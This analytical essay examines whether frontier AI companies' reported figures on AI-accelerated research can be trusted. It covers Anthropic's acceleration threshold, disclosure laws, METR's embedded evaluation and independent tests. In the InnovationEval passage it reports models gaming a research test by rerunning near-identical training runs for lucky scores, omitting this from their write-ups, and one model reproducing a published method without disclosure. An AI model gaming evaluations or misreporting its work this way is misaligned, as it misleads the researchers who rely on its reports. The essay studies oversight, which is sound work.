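Vague wording is most useful to a company when the exact figure would have consequences. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company intends to handle dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even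 faster progress.

Anthropic's plans for when it meets the threshold include recording critical development activity and using AI to look for threats from insiders, whether people or AI systems. They also include ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. These measures take money and attention, though they don't amount to a pause, and announcing that it had met the threshold would alarm people.

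In its August 2026 risk report, which covered its models as of July 15, Anthropic told the public that the doubling had not happened. As Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) relayed it, AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe that the work was moving twice as fast. METR read both the public report and the private version. Brinsa sets out the difference:

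| Statement | Rate of progress compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Public report | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private report | Central estimate just below 2, and more likely too high than too low |
| Private report, further comment | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation from one leading indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
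| Wording that METR considered more informative | Roughly 2 |

The public sentence was true of the central estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would also have been true of an estimate of 1.3. If each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the real factor exceeds 2 is about 1% for an estimate of 1.3 and about 46% for an estimate of 1.97. The chance in Anthropic's case would be somewhat lower than 46%, because the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still far above 1%. Readers could not tell from the public report which of these situations applied.

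In its review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then. METR complained that the public version understated the acceleration, but did not accuse Anthropic of inventing a number.

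Anthropic could also argue that the judgement is difficult. It was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had come mostly from factors other than AI, although it believed that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. The baseline is also debatable, because the policy compares the current pace with both the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. If that fastest period was 20% quicker than the average, a factor of 2 measured against the average becomes 1.67 measured against the fastest period. Careful people could therefore disagree from the same data about whether the company had met the threshold.

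None of this explains why Anthropic left out of the public version the comment that the true factor might exceed 2. Rivals would have learned very little from it about how to speed up their own research. Anthropic may have been shortening a complicated passage, and outsiders have no direct evidence of its motive, but the omission made the threshold look further away.

Anthropic did publish some unwelcome information. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in the same document Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of dangerous misbehaviour by its models from "very low" to "low", and revealed that it had a stronger internal model it did not plan to release. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company with volunteering a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. But Mowshowitz also expected that a company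 would find a way around a threshold it crossed in a way that seemed harmless, and warned that people rushing to release models will rationalise.

### The threshold met by expectation

On October 26, Anthropic stated in its share filing that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On November 2, it warned that it might be about to meet the threshold, and admitted that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened. METR published its findings on November 5. On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on the behaviour of its current models.

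The day before, Anthropic had written in Claude Mythos 5.2's system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card's statement is about a single model, while the other is about where the company expects its research to go.

Letting a company meet a threshold by expectation makes sense because benchmark scores reveal a faster trend only after the research behind them is over, so a company that waits for proof will act late. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It had also stopped METR from publishing the forecasts METR had seen. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's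 newsroom or on its policy page two days later.

The November statement does not prove that Anthropic should have said the same in August, because its research may have sped up and its forecasts may have changed in between. Cotra had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold, but that report described the situation in October. Because Anthropic based its decision on expectations, it could declare the threshold met without conceding that its August wording had been too reassuring.

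The type of document may also have mattered. The risk of being sued over a share filing gave Anthropic a reason to announce early in November, a reason it did not have in August.

### Why opposite pressures don't cancel

Different readers give a company reasons to push its figures in different directions. The examples below are consistent with these pressures but don't prove that the pressures caused them.

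| Source of pressure | Likely direction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Up | Anthropic's figure for code contributions in its share filing |
| Recruits and customers | Up | Fourfold output with the company's own model |
| Regulators | Down | Google's finding of no significant acceleration |
| A company's own safety threshold | Down | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Liability for failing to warn investors | Towards admitting danger | Anthropic's November statement |

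There is little reason to expect exaggerations and understatements to balance out, because they usually affect different figures. A company may overstate how much of its code AI writes and understate how fast its models are improving. The first figure is a percentage and the second is an acceleration factor, so they can't be averaged.

Even when two figures measure the same thing, their errors can differ in size. If the true factor is 2, an enthusiastic company might tell recruits it is 3, and a cautious safety team might tell regulators it is 1.9. Their average is 2.45, which is less accurate than the safety team's figure alone.

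Averaging figures from more companies reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias they all share. If five companies' figures each have an independent error of about 0.5, the average has an error of about 0.22. But if all five overstate their gains by 10%, the average is also 10% too high, and it would be just as wrong with 50 companies that did the same.

A company's incentive to be vague also changes as it approaches a threshold. If the threshold is 2, a company at 1.3 has no reason to be vague, since its exact figure is reassuring. A company at 1.97 has the most to gain from writing "less than 2", and it has less reason to be vague once it has announced that it has met the threshold. Even if the figure rises steadily, outsiders may see a long period of "not yet" followed by a sudden announcement, and conclude that something dramatic happened in the final month.

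### What a trend can still show

A figure can be too high every year and still show correctly how fast something is growing. Suppose a company's survey always overstates the effect of AI by half. It reports a threefold gain one year and a 4.5-fold gain the next, when the true gains are twofold and threefold. Both series grow by 50%:

4.5 ÷ 3 = 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5

A biased survey can show how a gain changes over time only if the bias stays the same. If the true gain rose from twofold to threefold, but the survey overstated it by 50% in the first year and by 100% in the second, the company would report a rise from threefold to sixfold, and readers would think that the gain had doubled. A fixed definition, fixed questions and a similar group of people make a stable bias more likely but don't guarantee it.

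Anthropic's staff surveys show how easily people could mistake unrelated figures for a trend. In August 2025, employees reported a 50% productivity gain. The March 2026 poll gave a fourfold gain in output, and the emoji polls that METR saw in October gave about twelvefold. The company asked different groups of people different questions, and one poll was an informal vote on Slack, so the results can't show that the effect of AI grew eightfold in 14 months, or at any other rate. They do support the conclusion that staff feel much more productive than they did.

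The August 2025 survey also includes a comparison, with similar weaknesses. Employees reported using Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and put the productivity gain at 50%, up from 20%, but they gave both earlier figures from memory. Anthropic noted that the gain roughly matched a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer when its engineering teams adopted Claude Code. That provides some support beyond people's impressions, but pull requests measure code, so they share the problems of the other code figures.

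Success rates are more useful for following a trend, as long as the tasks and the grading stay the same. Tom's Hardware (2026) relayed Anthropic's figure that Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That is strong evidence of improvement on those tasks, even if the grading was somewhat generous throughout.

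A percentage can't rise above 100, so later gains look smaller. When a success rate rises from 26% to 76%, the odds of success rise about ninefold. Another ninefold rise would take the rate to only about 97%, a gain of 21 points. Someone looking only at percentage points would wrongly conclude that progress had slowed by more than half. The share of code that AI writes and the share of research that it leads are also limited to 100%.

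A fixed definition also has to specify which models count. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic put its speed-up at no less than 1.5 about six weeks before the estimate reached 1.9. Part of that rise came from adding internal models, so it doesn't show how much research sped up over those weeks.

When a company has a good reason to change a definition, it can keep the trend comparable by publishing one period's figures under both definitions. If Anthropic had given its September 2026 code share in merged lines as well as in "contributions", readers could have worked out how much of the rise from over 80% to over 90% came from the change in units. Similarly, Anthropic could state whether its models would also have met the old definitions of its safety thresholds, which Mowshowitz found reworded in the August report.

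## Can rules or outside assessors make the figures dependable?

Anyone who wants to rely on companies' figures faces four problems. Some companies publish nothing, and those that do publish choose their own definitions. A figure may be false or misleading. And some accurate figures are so useful to rivals that a company has a legitimate reason to withhold them. Laws, outside assessors and tests of public models each help with some of these problems, but none solves all four.

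### What the law requires

California's frontier AI transparency act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including risk from its own use of its models. About every three months, each must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risk from that internal use. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

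When one of these developers releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. It may redact trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The act defines catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, so fast research doesn't count as a catastrophic risk in itself.

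New York revised its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The revised act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on computing by requiring a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU to record how many operations it used in training and give the figure to the EU's AI Office on request. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer of such a model must also evaluate it and document the results. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to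 fine companies that withhold requested information or give misleading answers.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. As Charnock and colleagues note, companies that follow the code are expected to describe how they have used each model, including to develop and evaluate other models. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when looking for systemic risks. Meta declined to sign the code when it appeared in July 2025. Companies that don't sign must satisfy the Act in some other way.

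| Rule | Internal use | Computing | Model capability | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic risk, about every three months | Only a threshold for coverage | Risk assessments for new models | State office sees the internal-use summaries; the public sees frameworks and model reports |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Quarterly summary of catastrophic risk | Only a threshold for coverage | Similar to California | State regulator sees the internal-use summaries; the public sees frameworks and model reports |
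| EU AI Act | No specific duty | Operations used in training | Evaluation results for the largest models | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | How the company has used each model | As in the Act | Detailed report on each of the largest models | AI Office; sometimes a public summary |

None of these rules requires a company to report an acceleration factor or the share of its research that AI does. CSET similarly wrote in January 2026 that the first transparency laws did not focus on indicators of AI research automation. The EU AI Act also does not apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, so a company might never have to document a model that it built only to speed up its own research.

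The EU comes closest to requiring a figure for compute efficiency, because officials could calculate one themselves. If a company's 2025 model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and its 2026 model reached the same benchmark scores with 5 × 10²⁵, compute efficiency rose fourfold. In practice the newer model usually scores higher, so officials would have to estimate how much computation the older methods would have needed to match it. They could not simply publish the figure for one company, though they might publish an industry average.

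SB 53 addresses false statements more than missing figures. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its own framework. It excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. If a framework includes a threshold for research acceleration, the ban could cover false statements about whether the company has met it. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than the $0.8 billion that Anthropic would have gained from a 1% higher share price.

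The companies also write these frameworks themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria to find out what each company had committed to, and noted that new laws increasingly build on such frameworks. Such a law can hold a company to its own definition of acceleration, but it doesn't make that definition comparable with a rival's, and it can't expose misreporting about a threshold the company never set.

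### Proposals for fuller disclosure

Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of what developers should disclose about models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data. This includes models that the company also sells. Developers would disclose scores on a few research benchmarks, the share of internal AI computing that these models use, how long they run without human steering, and the proportion of changes to the company's training systems that a human expert reviews. They would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly.

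Some of these questions would still produce figures that nobody could compare. Suppose two companies each use 40% of their internal AI computing for research and 60% for office work. If the first uses one model for everything, it could report 100%, because that model does some sensitive work. The second uses a separate model for research and reports 40%. A common template would have to specify whether to count by model or by task.

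The paper also picks four items to report first, because they offer large benefits at little risk to the company:

- which worrying model behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how far the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones
- what safety measures are in place
- how much of the training system's code a human expert reviews, and by what method

These are reasonable priorities for judging safety, but none of them measures the speed of research. The four also leave out the share of computing that goes to internal models, which is a better sign of automation. The rate of human review gives a hint. If experts reviewed 90% of changes one year and 30% the next, AI was probably doing more of the work with less supervision, though the company might also have dropped some needless checks.

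In its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), sent to the US government that March, METR proposed that the government itself measure how far AI had automated research inside the leading American developers. METR also asked for formal standards on how and when companies should measure dangerous capabilities, including the ability to automate AI research. It argued that companies could not ensure by themselves that everyone created and followed such standards, and suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology for the job. Shared standards would address incomparable definitions more directly than a list of questions does, since every company would have to use the same method.

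Even excellent figures might not settle the argument about where AI research is heading. CSET based its report on a closed workshop in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress towards a high degree of automation or progress that would slow and level off much earlier. CSET warned that new data might not resolve this disagreement, because the two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, if AI led half of all research tasks, one expert might see the start of a runaway acceleration, while another might think the remaining half would now limit the speed of progress. CSET still wanted better data, partly because participants agreed that a huge acceleration could happen in secret inside a company.

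### Would compulsory disclosure backfire?

Compulsory disclosure could hurt the leading company most, since its rivals have the most to learn from it. Charnock and colleagues partly accept this objection, noting that a visible shift of computing towards internal research could push competitors to do the same, and that details of how a company uses its models could reveal new techniques. To limit the harm, they suggest that companies publish only summaries or percentages, delay the release of some facts, and give the most sensitive ones to regulators or evaluators in confidence.

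Those measures protect the company from its rivals but not from the regulator. Charnock and colleagues admit that confidentiality can't stop officials from finding a company's practices inadequate. A company that fears regulation therefore has a reason to understate its automation in the private report to them. The paper argues that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because they leave a written record that others can later use against them. A record probably deters outright lies, but it deters wording such as "not yet by a factor of 2" less, because a company can defend that wording as true.

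A more drastic proposal is to help followers deliberately, by requiring any developer that uses a new model internally to offer the same model to researchers at competing companies. Having the best research tool would then give its maker no lead, so companies would have less reason to race to build one. A rival with better training data might even use the leader's model to overtake the leader.

The rule would make internal models' scores much easier to check. If rivals and independent evaluators could test the models, developers would have little to gain from hiding or inflating the scores. The rule would not reveal compute efficiency or how developers divide their computing. Developers could also evade it, for example by offering outsiders a weakened version or charging an absurd price. Trailing companies would catch up faster at first, which could speed up the whole field, and a purely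 American rule would leave Chinese developers free to keep their models private. It is also unclear whether companies would invest less, since strong coding models bring in a lot of revenue too.

The other objection is that companies may stop measuring what they would have to disclose. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR raised this problem in a June 2025 note and suggested that companies could share sensitive information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries instead of publishing it.

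A small example shows why that could help. Suppose that measuring its research speed helps a company to plan and is worth 5 to it. There is a 50% chance that the result will be embarrassing, and publishing an embarrassing result costs the company 20. If it must publish whatever it measures, it does better not to measure:

5 − 0.5 × 20 = −5

If the result goes only to a regulator, and an embarrassing one then costs 6, measuring is worthwhile:

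5 − 0.5 × 6 = 2

A law could require companies to measure their research capability as well as report the results. A company could still choose a method unlikely to reveal bad news, such as a small survey whose lowest answer option covers everything below 50%. The law would therefore need a standard method and someone who can check that companies follow it.

### What an invited assessor can and can't do

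In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff had moved into the company's offices by mid-October. Anthropic supplied their equipment and let them use its internal tools, but kept the right to have some sensitive findings redacted.

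METR published its general approach to this kind of work on October 14. METR's terms at Anthropic let the company redact non-public information, but METR could say whether its findings depended on the redacted material and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. These terms show readers when evidence is missing and they are relying on METR's judgement. They don't let anyone else check that judgement, as members of the British Parliament found when Anthropic refused to give them the full report.

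METR takes no funding from AI companies, though it accepts a large amount of free use of their models. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. Donors provide most of its money. METR's *Updates* page records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. An evaluator that doesn't depend on fees from the companies it studies is freer to displease them, but it still needs them to give it access.

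In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

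The point about authority is hard to answer. A bank can't end its supervisor's examination, but Anthropic stopped METR's check on how it divided its computing power before METR had reached a conclusion. The record on independence is better than Gyges suggests. In May, METR (2026) publicly criticized the argument in Anthropic's February risk report even though it agreed with the conclusion. A friendly evaluator could easily have left that criticism out.

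Miles Brundage and co-authors proposed a fuller scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Auditors would get deep but secure access to private information, check whether a company's safety and security claims are true, and compare its practices with recognised standards. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors work for a limited time and rely heavily on information the company provides. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

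METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic using records and interviews that the company could decline to provide, which seems closer to the bottom of this scale than the top. Stating the level would help readers, because "independently assessed" can describe anything from a few interviews to permanent access to the company's systems. The higher levels would make it harder to hide a false figure, but they would help less with definitions. An auditor who confirms that AI leads 26% of research tasks has not confirmed that this count measures research speed.

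Assessors who need an invitation can't examine a company that doesn't invite them. METR's acceleration factor covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether OpenAI or Google is speeding up more or less than Anthropic. If the companies with the most reassuring results are the ones that invite evaluators, the assessed companies will look safer than the industry as a whole, even if every assessment is accurate. Public pressure may persuade some companies to take part, but a developer with few customers in the United States or Europe has little reason to respond to it. Only a legal right of entry would remove the choice, and it would apply only within the jurisdiction that granted it.

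### Measuring without permission

Outsiders can avoid needing a company's consent by testing models that anyone can buy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether a model can make a research discovery by itself. Owen and Bye gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each, cut off their internet access, and told them to invent a technique for post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's abilities. They compared the results with a recent method, developed by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that described this method.

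Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and with similar running times the figure was 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise their scores. Fable 5 barely mentioned this in its write-up, and Sol left it out. A developer that relied on such agents would need researchers to check their claims, and a count of agent-workdays doesn't include the time this takes.

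The test is a useful check on claims about automated researchers because the developers didn't choose the task or the scoring. It covers only one discovery, though, and it doesn't contradict METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, because an agent that can't invent a training method on its own may still save a researcher days of work on each experiment.

InnovationEval also goes out of date quickly. By the time Owen and Bye finished their write-up, newer models had probably been trained on the human researchers' paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method without saying so, and it still fell short of the original. The test therefore needs a new discovery for each generation of models, one too recent to be in their training data.

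METR's long-running measure, the time horizon, rates models by how long people take to do the tasks that the models can complete. The original chart, from March 2025, showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months, and newer models have improved faster than that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on public models on November 20, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

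The models did worse on judgement than on coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of AI research is closer to this kind of work than to a coding task with an automatic score, so a rising time horizon on coding tasks may overstate how much of it AI can take over.

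Outside estimates of AI capability can differ widely from companies' internal figures. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons that outsiders had extrapolated from Epoch's index. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The comparison mixes tidy test problems with messy real work, and the extrapolated values are not METR's own measurements. Naam could find the gap only because both companies had chosen to publish their internal figures, so independent estimates don't remove the need for voluntary disclosure.

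Independent and internal measures can also differ on whether progress has sped up. OpenAI's published data on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, showed a break from the earlier trend, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's equivalent, the MCI, did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's suggested explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output when they work on a problem. A model might then predict text much better without making equally good use of the extra steps that help it solve hard test questions. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a note it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

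Outside evaluators also have limited time and money. METR warns on its page for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results for some public models may be delayed or never appear. Surveys are another option that doesn't require any company's consent. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers how they used AI at work. Such answers have the usual weaknesses of self-reports, but employers can't redact them.

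The most serious limit is that outsiders can't test unreleased models, which do much of the work inside the companies. If the delay between internal use and release were steady, outsiders would see the right trend a few months late, but a growing delay can hide an acceleration completely.

Suppose a company's best internal model gains one index point a month until January and two points a month afterwards. In January the company releases a model that is two months old. By July the company has become more cautious, and it releases a model that is five months old, from February.

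| | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best internal model | 100 | 112 | 12 |
| Newest public model | 98 | 102 | 4 |

Outsiders had been seeing a gain of one point a month. Over these six months they see about 0.7 points a month and conclude that progress has slowed by a third, when it has doubled. This error is most likely when a company becomes worried about its models and holds them back for longer, which is also when the public most needs an accurate figure. A company could correct much of the error by publishing the date its staff began using each model. Rivals would learn very little from that date about how to build the model. None of the laws in California, New York or the EU requires a company to publish it.
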